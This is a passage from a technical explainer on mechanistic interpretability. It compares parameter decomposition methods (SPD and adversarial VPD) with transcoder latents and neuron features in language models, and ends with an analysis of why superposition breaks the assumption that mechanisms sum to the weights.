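SPD draws r uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent. One random draw per training step was enough. The loss is the difference between the masked model's output and the original's, measured both with all matrices masked and with one layer masked at a time. This loss alone would be lowest if every g were 1, because nothing would be removed, so SPD also penalizes the size of g. The penalty does not apply to the subcomponents themselves, so it does not shrink them.

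Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD with 20 subcomponents on the superposition model with five features. Five of the subcomponents each came to represent one column of the matrix, and the other 15 ended up close to zero. This is the split by columns from the pentagon example. The recovered columns had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true ones and were on average 0.7% too short.

In a second test, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, only a few of which were active at a time. SPD split the input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, and the output matrix into 50 that were all needed whenever any input was active. The conditions do not determine how to divide pieces that are always needed together, so the 50 subcomponents can be re-mixed freely and only their sum is meaningful. APD had split the same output matrix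 into about 100 pieces, one for each input, but Bushnaq and colleagues now attribute that result to a badly chosen number of active components.

Other researchers then applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, no application of SPD had measured how the model behaves under deliberately chosen worst-case removals of subcomponents.

### Adversarial masks

Random masks test the average case, which can be very different from the worst one. Suppose 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each change the same output, half by 0.01 and half by −0.01. With all of them present, the effects cancel. With random masks, the sum is typically around 0.3. But if we keep the positive ones and remove the negative ones, the sum is 50.

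This problem occurred in language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks only, they could find choices of r for which the model's output was worse than random. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use), therefore uses both random masks and adversarial ones. To find the adversarial masks, a separate optimiser adjusts r at each training step to increase the difference between the masked output and the original one. The subcomponents and the predictor of g are then trained to reduce that difference.

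Requiring perfect resistance to such masks would be too strict. In a network with superposition, unused mechanisms add small amounts of interference that mostly cancel, as in the example above. If the optimiser could choose a separate r for every text, it could always find a combination in which the interference doesn't cancel, and almost every subcomponent would then count as needed. Someone who edits a model usually makes one change, such as removing the subcomponents used in biology, and applies it to many texts. They need to know whether that change affects texts about other subjects.

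Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit the optimiser. When they evaluate a decomposition, the optimiser must use the same r for every text in a batch. During training, they save compute by keeping the values of r from one batch to the next and updating them three times per step. Because the texts keep changing, r can't be fitted closely to any one of them.

### The five loss terms

VPD also introduced the residual component Δ, which makes the sum equal W by definition, whereas SPD only trained the subcomponents to sum to approximately W. The causal importance of Δ is always 0, so masks can remove all or part of it, as with any other unneeded component. If Δ contained something that the model uses, removing it would change the output and raise the loss. Δ can have any rank, unlike a subcomponent, and a further loss term keeps it small.

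| Loss term | What it measures | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks | 0.5 | Unneeded pieces can be removed, on average |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under masks chosen to increase it | 0.5 | Unneeded pieces can be removed in bad cases too |
| Importance | Sum of g^p over all subcomponents | 0.0002 | Few pieces are needed per input |
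| Frequency | g^p times a logarithm of how often the subcomponent is needed | 0.0001 | Each piece is simple |
| Size of Δ | Mean squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 | The subcomponents alone nearly sum to the weights |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, here over the next token, is from another. It is zero when they are identical.

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty on a causal importance of 0.1 is only 0.01 at p = 2 but rises to 0.40 at p = 0.4, while a value of 1 is penalised by 1 throughout. Reducing small values to exactly zero therefore becomes worthwhile late in training. Bushnaq and colleagues begin with a high exponent because it makes the optimisation easier.

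The frequency term adds a larger penalty for one subcomponent that is needed half the time than it adds in total for two that are each needed a quarter of the time. This discourages using one subcomponent for two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that this is the right measure of simplicity, and they regard finding a general one as an open problem.

The weight on Δ is ten million, which is so large because the entries of Δ are tiny. At the end of training their mean square was 0.0000024, so the weighted term contributed 24 to a total loss of 24.6.

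Training ran for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, about 13 billion tokens in total. That is a quarter of the tokens Bushnaq and colleagues used to train the language model itself, and more than 200 times the number Dunefsky and colleagues used for their transcoders.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism may involve several. A mechanism in an MLP layer would usually need part of the input matrix to drive certain neurons and part of the output matrix to pass on the result. In APD, each parameter component could include both parts from the start. SPD and VPD have to group the subcomponents afterwards, and the researchers call these groups parameter components too.

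In the small networks studied in 2025, the right groups were obvious. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues merge subcomponents when doing so shortens the description of what the model uses. A group is needed whenever any of its subcomponents is needed. Each time a group is needed, it adds log₂(k) to the description's length to identify it among the k groups, plus α for each subcomponent in it, where α is a constant chosen by the researcher.

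Suppose there are 10,000 groups and α is 10. Two subcomponents that are each needed at 100 positions have a total description length of 200 × (13.3 + 10), or about 4,660, when kept separate. If they are needed together at 90 of those positions, the merged group is needed at 110 positions and its description length is 110 × (13.3 + 20), or about 3,660, so they are merged. If they are needed together at only 10, the merged group is needed at 190 positions and its description length is about 6,320, so they are kept separate.

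The procedure starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges a pair of groups, chosen at random from the few best pairs. It uses the grouping reached when further merging no longer shortens the description.

Grouping is the least developed part of the method. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully. The procedure compares subcomponents only at the same token position, so it misses mechanisms whose parts act on different tokens. Because grouping comes after training, the masks treat two subcomponents of one mechanism as separately removable, which is stricter than necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, because they found most single subcomponents interpretable on their own.

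### How well the language model's decomposition meets the conditions

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the model's four blocks, but not the embedding or the matrix that turns the final vector into predictions. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they started with, 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these had a causal importance above zero at a given token position. That is 2.1% of those in use, or between eight and nine per matrix, whereas the MLP matrices have rank up to 768. The number per position ranges from 19 in the second block to 92 in the last.

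The pieces sum exactly to the weights only if we include Δ. To find out how much this matters, Bushnaq and colleagues left Δ out and measured the cross-entropy, the model's average loss when predicting the next token. They then repeated the measurement with various masks, and converted each loss into the share of the original training computation that the model had used when it first reached that loss.

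| Subcomponents kept, without Δ | Cross-entropy | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, scaled by random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| All, scaled by g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing only Δ raises the loss by 0.01, so the model depends very little on it. The 82.4% looks worse than it is because the loss falls very slowly near the end of training.

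Keeping only the subcomponents with a causal importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23, which means the model gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability (as a geometric mean). If the values of g were perfect, removing everything else would make no difference, so the 205 subcomponents only approximate what the model uses at a position. Random masks raise the loss less because they leave an unneeded subcomponent at half strength on average.

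The decomposition is furthest from meeting the third condition. Bushnaq and colleagues let the optimiser search for harmful masks for longer and longer:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random masks give a divergence of about 0.24. After 20 steps it is more than three times as high, though the model's text is still not complete nonsense. The divergence is far higher after more steps. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So some ways of removing supposedly unneeded subcomponents make the model much worse than blind guessing, even though the same removal must apply to a whole batch of 128 texts.

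How serious this is depends on what the decomposition is for. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that it needs to withstand only the removals that someone might realistically make, which may not include masks that take hundreds of steps to find. But they don't know how robust it must be for explanations of single texts to combine into an explanation of the whole model. They expect better training could make the decomposition considerably more robust.

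The conditions also don't single out one set of pieces in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. It was only 0.28 for the rank-one matrices, because the similarity of two such matrices is the product of the similarities of their directions. The runs therefore overlap somewhat, but most subcomponents have no close counterpart in another run. Training may not be finding the best solution. Bushnaq and colleagues also think it quite possible that there is no single best solution, and that many different sets of subcomponents describe the same weights equally faithfully.

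## When one latent corresponds to one subcomponent

A single subcomponent can't match a latent because their directions differ in dimension. A latent spans the whole MLP layer, while a subcomponent belongs to only one of the layer's matrices. In the language model of Bushnaq and colleagues, both of a latent's directions have 768 entries, whereas an MLP subcomponent has one direction with 768 entries and one with 3,072.

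### A latent and a pair of subcomponents

A latent corresponds most naturally to a pair of subcomponents, U_in V_in^T from the input matrix and U_out V_out^T from the output matrix. We can compare V_in with the latent's encoder row e, and U_out with its decoder column d, because all four are directions in the residual stream. U_in and V_out have one entry per neuron and no counterpart in the latent. They determine how the two subcomponents connect. If they are nonzero on non-overlapping sets of neurons, nothing passes from the first subcomponent to the second.

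Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe such a pair in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. In their parameter decomposition, each rank-one piece of a weight matrix is active together with one sparse feature of the residual stream. One piece of the input matrix is active on text about NBC, ABC and Fox. Its strongest link is to a piece of the output matrix that is active on news-related text in general. Together, the two pieces read "news organisation" and write something like "news", which a single latent could also do. Cao and colleagues score a link by multiplying U_in · V_out by the average strength of the first piece on tokens where the second is active. The general formula has no term for the activation function, although the signal passes through that function in an MLP layer.

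The formulas for one latent and one subcomponent look much alike. A latent contributes

ReLU(e · x + b) d

to the transcoder's prediction. If we scale a subcomponent by its causal importance g, it contributes

g (V · x) U

to the output of its matrix. To line the two up, we can write the ReLU as a switch h, which is 1 when e · x exceeds −b and 0 otherwise. The latent's contribution is then h (e · x + b) d.

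| | Latent | Subcomponent |
|---|---|---|
| Read direction | e | V |
| Write direction | d | U |
| Switch | h, either 0 or 1 | g, anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| What sets the switch | e · x alone | A separate network that receives activations from the whole text |
| Constant added when active | b d | None |
| Sign of the dot product | Above the threshold −b | Positive or negative |

Cao and colleagues point out that the remaining differences disappear if we leave out the bias, set V = e and U = d, and let g be 1 when e · x is positive and 0 otherwise. The subcomponent's formula then becomes ReLU(e · x) d, so they classify the transcoder as a kind of parameter decomposition. They also train transcoders to imitate single weight matrices, which gives latents and subcomponents the same endpoints. Only the formulas match, though, and the latents need not add up to the matrix. A latent with h = 0 also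 contributes nothing to the transcoder, whereas g = 0 only means that we may remove the subcomponent's contribution, (V · x) U, which is still present in the unedited model.

### What counts as the same piece

Five tests would establish that a latent and a pair of subcomponents are the same piece:

- The encoder row e points the same way as V_in.
- The decoder column d points the same way as U_out.
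- The latent is active on the inputs where both subcomponents have a causal importance above zero.
- Subtracting the latent's contribution from the layer's output changes the model's behaviour in the same way as removing the subcomponents from the weights.
- No other latent passes these tests with the same pair, and no other pair passes them with the same latent.

The tests of direction need only the weights. A cosine near 1 in both would mean that the matrices d e^T and U_out V_in^T are nearly the same up to size. To get a single score, we can treat each matrix as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the two lists. The sum of the products of matching entries factorises:

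Σ_jk (d_j e_k)(U_j V_k) = (d · U)(e · V)

The length of each list factorises too, into |d| |e| and |U| |V|. The cosine of two rank-one matrices is therefore the cosine of their write directions times the cosine of their read directions. If both cosines are 0.7, the matrices have a cosine of 0.49. For the matrices to have a cosine of 0.7, two equal direction cosines would each have to be about 0.84.

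Researchers often use a cosine of 0.7 as the cutoff for a match. This is far above chance, since the best match among a few thousand random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.13. But a match at 0.7 is still loose, because only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. If both vectors of a rank-one matrix match at 0.7, the share for the matrix is 0.49², or 24%.

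Reversing both directions of a subcomponent changes nothing, because (−U)(−V)^T = U V^T, but reversing both directions of a latent produces a different latent. For example, a latent with e = (1, 0), b = −0.5 and d = (0, 2) contributes (0, 3) at x = (2, 1). If we reverse its directions to e = (−1, 0) and d = (0, −2), the dot product of e and x is −2 and the latent is inactive. A subcomponent with V = (1, 0) and U = (0, 2) gives (0, 4) at this input whether or not we reverse it.

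We can reverse each subcomponent in a pair independently. Reversing U_in and V_in flips the signs of both the cosine between V_in and e and the product U_in · V_out, so a cosine of −0.9 on the read side does not rule out a match. The product of the two cosines and U_in · V_out keeps its sign under these reversals, and for a match it should be positive. In their analysis of attention layers, Bushnaq and colleagues choose a subcomponent's sign by averaging V · x over the tokens where the subcomponent is causally important. This works if one sign dominates, but they also saw indications that some subcomponents do one job when V · x is strongly positive and an unrelated job when it is strongly negative. A single latent could match only one of those jobs.

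### A layer in which each neuron does one job

A latent and a pair can pass all five tests. Suppose an MLP layer has ReLU neurons, each neuron responds to one property of the input, and few neurons are active at once. A transcoder with one latent per neuron can then reproduce the layer with zero error. Latent i has the same read direction, bias and write direction as neuron i, so e = w_i, b = b_i and d = o_i. L0 is the number of active neurons, which is small by assumption.

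The weights split up in the same way. Let n_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. Then

W_in = Σ_i n_i w_i^T

W_out = Σ_i o_i n_i^T

Both sums are exact, so the residual component Δ is zero. For neuron i, V_in is w_i and U_out is o_i, which are also the latent's two directions. U_in and V_out are both n_i, so the pair connects only through neuron i.

If the latents of the three-latent transcoder from the earlier example are the actual neurons of a layer, we can compare removing a latent with removing a subcomponent. At x = (2, 1), setting latent 3 to zero changed the output from (1.5, 2.5) to (0.5, 3). Removing neuron 3's input-matrix subcomponent gives the same output, because the neuron then receives only its bias of −0.5 and outputs zero. Removing its output-matrix subcomponent also gives (0.5, 3). However, partially removing the two subcomponents can have different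 effects. Halving the output-matrix subcomponent halves the neuron's contribution, but halving the input-matrix subcomponent reduces the neuron's dot product from 1 to 0.5, which the bias cancels, so the neuron contributes nothing.

The subcomponents of an inactive neuron should have a causal importance of zero. Neuron 2 receives 1 − 2 = −1 at the same input. If we scale its input-matrix subcomponent by a mask m, it receives m − 2, which is negative for every m between 0 and 1. The neuron stays off, so we can remove either of its subcomponents without changing the output.

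This correspondence between latent and subcomponent requires a bias of zero or below. A neuron with a bias of 0.5 and a dot product of −1 is inactive, and so is the latent that copies it. Removing the neuron's input-matrix subcomponent leaves only the bias of 0.5, which turns the neuron on. The subcomponent is needed to keep the neuron off, so its causal importance is above zero even though the latent's activation is zero.

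It does not require one neuron per job. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have the same read direction w and the same bias, so that their activations are always equal. One latent with write direction o_1 + o_2 reproduces both. In the input matrix, the single subcomponent (n_1 + n_2) w^T drives both neurons. The output matrix needs o_1 n_1^T + o_2 n_2^T, which equals

½ (o_1 + o_2)(n_1 + n_2)^T + ½ (o_1 − o_2)(n_1 − n_2)^T

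The second term depends on the difference between two equal activations, so it is always zero and never needed. The latent again matches a single pair of subcomponents, although neither the latent nor the pair corresponds to a single neuron. A latent that doesn't match a neuron could therefore still match a pair of subcomponents.

In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, hundreds or thousands of neurons were active at each token, so a transcoder that copied them all would not be sparse. Training may also fail to find an exact copy when one exists. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, using the same form and the same number of neurons (10,240). Only 72.6% of the original neurons had a counterpart with cosines above 0.7 on both sides. When the new layer had half as many neurons, this fell to 28.2%, even though the imitation was still fairly accurate.

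### How often transcoders copy neurons

The derivation does not determine how much of a trained transcoder consists of neuron copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

These models have gated MLP layers, with two input matrices instead of one. Each neuron takes one dot product with its row of the gate matrix, p, and another with its row of the up matrix, q. Its activation is s(p) q, which can be strongly positive or strongly negative. When p is large, s(p) is close to p, so the activation is close to p q. The direction in which it changes fastest is then

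q × (gate row) + p × (up row)

This points along the sum of the two rows if p and q are about equal, and along their difference if q is about −p. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. One unit reads along the sum and the other along the difference, and the two units write the neuron's output column with opposite signs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also keep only the strongest activations at each token, usually 32 to 128. This sparsified MLP layer has the form of a narrow transcoder whose latents are neurons.

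They then compared every latent with every neuron. They called a latent a neuron feature if its encoder row and decoder column both had a high cosine with the directions of the same neuron. In most of the transcoders, these latents formed a separate cluster rather than the upper end of a continuous range. The cluster began at a cosine between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the transcoder, and they used cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.7.

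The following figures use 0.7. "Activity" counts each latent once for every token on which it is active. The halves are the model's earlier and later layers.

| Model | Neuron features among latents, later half | Share of activity, earlier half | Share of activity, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
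| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

For the two smallest Gemma 3 models, these are the sparser of two transcoders. Neuron features are a minority of latents everywhere, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as the others, so they account for much of a transcoder's activity on a typical token. Their share of activity was higher in the later half in 11 of the 13 transcoders.

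Shabalin and Piotrowski summarise the result as over half of all activity in late layers, but whether this holds depends on the cutoff and the layer. With a cutoff of 0.7, the share averaged over the later half of the layers exceeds 50% for seven of the 13 transcoders. With a cutoff of 0.6, the share measured two-thirds of the way through the model exceeds 50% for most of them and reaches 82.8% for Gemma 3 27B.

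The share of latents that copy a neuron mostly reflects the transcoder's width. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, so once a transcoder has copied them, any extra latents must be something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with about 32,000 to a million latents on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. As width increased, the share of neurons whose output column matched some latent's decoder column rose from 78% to 93% at 256,000 latents and then stopped rising.

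### Activity, removal and one-to-one matching

A match in direction is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to a neuron if the two are active on different inputs. To test for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a neuron's activation predicts whether its latent is active, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They chose latents whose decoder columns closely matched a neuron but whose encoder rows varied.

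| Cosine between encoder row and neuron | Median prediction score |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 1.00 |

The jump at 0.7 is good evidence that the cutoff isn't arbitrary, at least for the Gemma 3 4B transcoders in this test. It also shows that a match in write direction alone is not enough. However, neuron features are active less often than their neurons, so each behaves like its neuron with a higher threshold. In layer 22, the tokens on which a typical neuron feature was active were about a third as many as those on which its neuron was among the 32 strongest.

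The median matched neuron in this layer had two matching latents, usually one for each sign of its activation, with an occasional extra copy. If we treat the two signs as separate units, the correspondence is close to one-to-one.

The best evidence on removal comes from addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that are important for addition, and setting them to zero lowers accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same part of the residual stream, 63 of which closely match a neuron's decoder column. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, almost as low as zeroing the neurons did.

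However, the 63 close matches alone lowered it only to 75.2%. The other 24 had no noticeable effect alone, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the gap between 75.2% and 30.6%, because the gap suggests that the 24 latents have an effect once the others are gone. The group of latents is roughly equivalent to the group of neurons, but the experiment doesn't establish that each latent is equivalent to its own neuron.

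### Comparing slopes with the Jacobian

Matching latents with single neurons would miss a latent that correctly represents several neurons at once. Comparing Jacobians accounts for such latents. A layer's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the rate at which output coordinate j changes with input coordinate k. It is the sum of o_i w_i^T over the active neurons for a ReLU layer, and the sum of d e^T over the active latents for a transcoder with ReLU or JumpReLU latents.

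In the three-neuron example, neurons 1 and 3 are active at x = (2, 1). Neuron 1 contributes the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and neuron 3 contributes the matrix with rows (2, −2) and (−1, 1). The Jacobian is their sum, with rows (2, −2) and (1, 1). Increasing the first input coordinate by 0.1 should therefore change the output by (0.2, 0.1), and the output does go from (1.5, 2.5) to (1.7, 2.6).

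A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately on the training text and still have the wrong Jacobian. The layer's Jacobian comes directly from its weights, so a latent that corresponds to part of the weights should account for part of the Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two Jacobians by their cosine, treating each matrix as one long vector. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3. Using only the neuron features among the active latents gave the same value, while using only the other latents gave about 0.05. Six Gemma Scope transcoders showed a similar pattern, except in the last few layers. In late layers, keeping only the strongest neurons, as many as there were active latents, gave a cosine 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

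The method can score a latent that combines several neurons as highly as one that copies a single neuron. Suppose N active neurons have perpendicular read directions and perpendicular write directions, all of length 1. A latent that copies one neuron has a cosine of 1/√N with the Jacobian. If a latent combines m of these neurons equally, its read and write directions each have a cosine of 1/√m with those of each neuron. Each neuron then adds (1/√m)(1/√m) = 1/m to the overlap with the Jacobian, so the m neurons together add 1. Dividing by the Jacobian's norm, √N, again gives a cosine of 1/√N. Combining several neurons therefore can't explain the other latents' low scores, if they combine them correctly.

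The comparison gives more weight to strongly active neurons, because in a gated layer a neuron's slope grows with p and q. A latent that represents weakly active neurons would score low even if it did so perfectly. The Jacobian also describes only the effects of very small changes to the input. Removing a latent or a subcomponent is a large change, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the other latents respond correctly to large changes.

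### What changes from one training run to the next

A latent that reflects the layer and not just the training run should appear again in a second run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a latent as recurring if its cosine similarity with some latent in the other run was above 0.7 for both directions.

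| Latents in the transcoder | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

At the smallest width, 94% of neuron features recurred, compared with about 9% of the other latents. At a million latents, the figures were 91% and about 1%. The number of recurring latents hardly grew between widths of 256,000 and a million. It stayed close to 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the layer, counting each neuron once for each sign.

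JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. With about 262,000 latents, they had roughly 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 recurring latents. Even if every neuron feature recurred, four-fifths of the recurring latents would not be neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these latents. They matter here because most of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU, and because a recurring latent that isn't a neuron feature is a good candidate for a subcomponent pair that spans several neurons.

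Many latents' encoder rows also still point partly in their random starting directions after training. In TopK transcoders with about 262,000 latents, the encoder rows of neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to their starting directions. For the other latents, the median cosine with the starting direction was 0.48, and many were above 0.8.

This limits how well such latents could match subcomponents. If an encoder row has a cosine of c with its starting direction, its cosine with any direction perpendicular to that start is at most √(1 − c²). A subcomponent's read direction comes from a separate training run, so it will be nearly perpendicular to the transcoder's random start. The limit is 0.88 for c = 0.48, but only 0.6 for c = 0.8. Because 0.6 is below the usual cutoff, a latent with c = 0.8 could not match any subcomponent, however good the parameter decomposition was.

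JumpReLU is again an exception. Shabalin and Piotrowski had saved the starting values of only one JumpReLU transcoder, and most of its latents still in use had moved far from those values, including the ones that were not neuron features.

Some TopK transcoders were also initialized with encoder rows along neuron directions, plus a little noise. After training, 92% of their encoder rows still had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. They reached a similar error to the randomly initialized transcoders, but faster. A wide range of read directions can therefore give a similar error, and a latent could fail to match a subcomponent because of the starting point alone.

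### From neurons to subcomponents

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results connect many latents to neurons, but they did not test subcomponents. A latent that copies a neuron corresponds to a subcomponent pair only if the parameter decomposition also splits the weights neuron by neuron. It may not, since SPD found 100 input-matrix subcomponents in the small network that had only 50 neurons.

Even if both kinds of piece resembled the same neuron, they might not resemble each other. If two directions have cosines a and b with a third, the lowest possible cosine between them is

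ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For a = b = 0.9, this is 0.62, but for a = b = 0.7 it is −0.02, so the two could be perpendicular. A latent and a subcomponent that each loosely match the same neuron therefore may not match each other, and researchers would have to compare them directly.

The gated layers are also harder to compare because they have three weight matrices, so a latent's partner would consist of three subcomponents, one each from the gate, up and output matrices. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that a neuron's gate and up rows are roughly perpendicular. If they are also of similar length, their sum has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. A latent that copied a neuron perfectly would therefore barely pass the 0.7 cutoff against the neuron's gate or up subcomponent. It would be better to compare the latent with the sum or difference of the two read directions. The model that Bushnaq and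 colleagues decomposed has ordinary GELU layers, which don't have this problem, but nobody has measured the share of neuron features there in the same way.

Some latents that aren't neuron features may still correspond to one subcomponent. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", one to other colours, and one to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". In a TopK transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents that responded only to "red". One latent's decoder column had a cosine of 0.73 with its nearest neuron and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons. An output-matrix subcomponent that reads those four neurons could have the same write direction. This is a single example, which Shabalin and Piotrowski call preliminary.

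Other latents may not correspond to any subcomponent that affects the model's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLP layers' outputs with those of the sparsified neurons, corrected by a trained linear map. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the layer outputs were less accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transcoders, because the linear map was also trained to keep predictions accurate and the transcoders were not. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what a transcoder learns improves its imitation of the layer without affecting the model's behaviour. VPD evaluates subcomponents by their effect on the model's final output, so it would tend to mark the corresponding parts of the weights as unneeded.

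None of Shabalin and Piotrowski, Bushnaq and colleagues, or Cao and colleagues reports a one-to-one matching between latents and subcomponents. Such a matching would be straightforward with the single-matrix transcoders of Cao and colleagues, because their latents have the same input and output spaces as the subcomponents, so the product of two cosines would be enough to compare their directions. Cao and colleagues instead measured whether latents and subcomponents have similar meanings to the features they affect. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and paired each latent or subcomponent with the feature it influenced most. A language model then compared texts on which the two were active, giving 3 points for similar meanings, 2 if it was unsure and 1 for different meanings.

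On an input matrix of GPT-2 small, transcoder latents scored 0.94 points above random pairings, and VPD subcomponents scored 0.31 points above. On an attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, the margins were 0.64 and 0.17. Both latents and subcomponents were therefore somewhat related to features in the same activations, the latents more strongly, although the researchers were running a method that competes with their own. But a latent and a subcomponent can each resemble some feature without resembling each other.

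## Superposition and the requirement that the pieces sum to the weights

A transcoder's latents only have to predict the layer's output, but subcomponents must add up to a weight matrix. Parameter decomposition therefore relies on weight linearity, the assumption that mechanisms add up to the weights. Each piece must also be able to carry out its mechanism by itself on inputs that need no other mechanism. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the paper that introduced APD, has argued that researchers should not take weight linearity for granted. His main example is a matrix of four numbers.

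### Three features in a plane

Suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions, with directions f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and f_3 = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The network then applies the matrix 5I, where I is the identity matrix, which multiplies every vector by 5. The obvious way to split this matrix is to give each feature a rank-one piece, 5 f_i f_i^T, which projects a vector onto the feature's direction and multiplies the result by 5.

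| Piece | Rows of the piece | Output when only feature 1 is present |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (5, 0) and (0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Feature 2 | (1.25, −2.17) and (−2.17, 3.75) | (1.25, −2.17) |
| Feature 3 | (1.25, 2.17) and (2.17, 3.75) | (1.25, 2.17) |
| Sum | (7.5, 0) and (0, 7.5) | (7.5, 0) |

Each piece gives the right output for its own feature, but the pieces sum to 7.5I instead of 5I. When only feature 1 is present, the piece for feature 2 reads −0.5 and writes −2.5 f_2, which points partly along f_1. The two minus signs cancel, so the overlap adds to the output. Heimersheim could not find another split by feature that made sense.

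His example stops there, but we can extend it by trying to repair the sum. If we lower the factor in each piece from 5 to 10/3, the pieces sum to 5I. But when only feature 1 is present, its own piece supplies (3.33, 0), and the other two pieces must supply the rest of the correct output, (5, 0). All three pieces are therefore needed even when only one feature is present. Splitting the matrix by coordinates takes only two pieces, and only one of them is needed for feature 1.

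We could instead keep the factor of 5 and set the residual component Δ to −2.5I. This fails in the same way as the earlier example of an identity matrix with an extra diagonal piece. When only feature 1 is present, removing Δ alone gives (7.5, 0), and removing the other two pieces while keeping Δ gives (2.5, 0).

Different read directions don't help either. A piece that contributes nothing when feature 2 or feature 3 is present alone would need a read direction perpendicular to both f_2 and f_3. These two directions span the plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

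ReLU latents avoid this problem, at a price. Take three latents with read directions f_i, write directions 5 f_i and no bias:

| Features present | Dot products with f_1, f_2, f_3 | Transcoder's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (1.25, 2.17) | (2.5, 4.33) |
| 1, and 2 at a fifth of full strength | 0.9, −0.3, −0.6 | (4.5, 0) | (4.5, 0.87) |

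The transcoder is exact when only one feature is present because the ReLU removes the negative overlaps. When features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, it gives half the correct output. When feature 1 is at full strength and feature 2 is weak, the latent for feature 2 stays off.

An exact transcoder also exists, with four latents that read (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and each write five times the direction they read. It splits the matrix by coordinates, with one latent for each sign. Features 2 and 3 each activate two of these latents, whereas any single feature activates only one latent in the three-latent transcoder. If features seldom occur together, a sparsity penalty can therefore favour the three-latent transcoder, even though its pieces do not sum to the matrix.

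### How large the excess can be

For n features in d dimensions, a similar calculation gives the size of the mismatch. Let the f_i be directions of length 1, spread so evenly that the sum of f_i f_i^T is some multiple of the identity, cI. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 1 for each f_i f_i^T and cd for cI. So n = cd, and

Σ_i f_i f_i^T = (n/d) I

The same factor applies to any matrix W. If each feature has a piece that reads f_i and writes the correct output W f_i, the pieces sum to (n/d) W. To make them sum to W, we would have to multiply every piece by d/n, and each feature's own piece would then supply a fraction d/n of the output for that feature.

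| Features | Dimensions | Sum of the pieces, relative to the matrix | Own piece's share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 67% |
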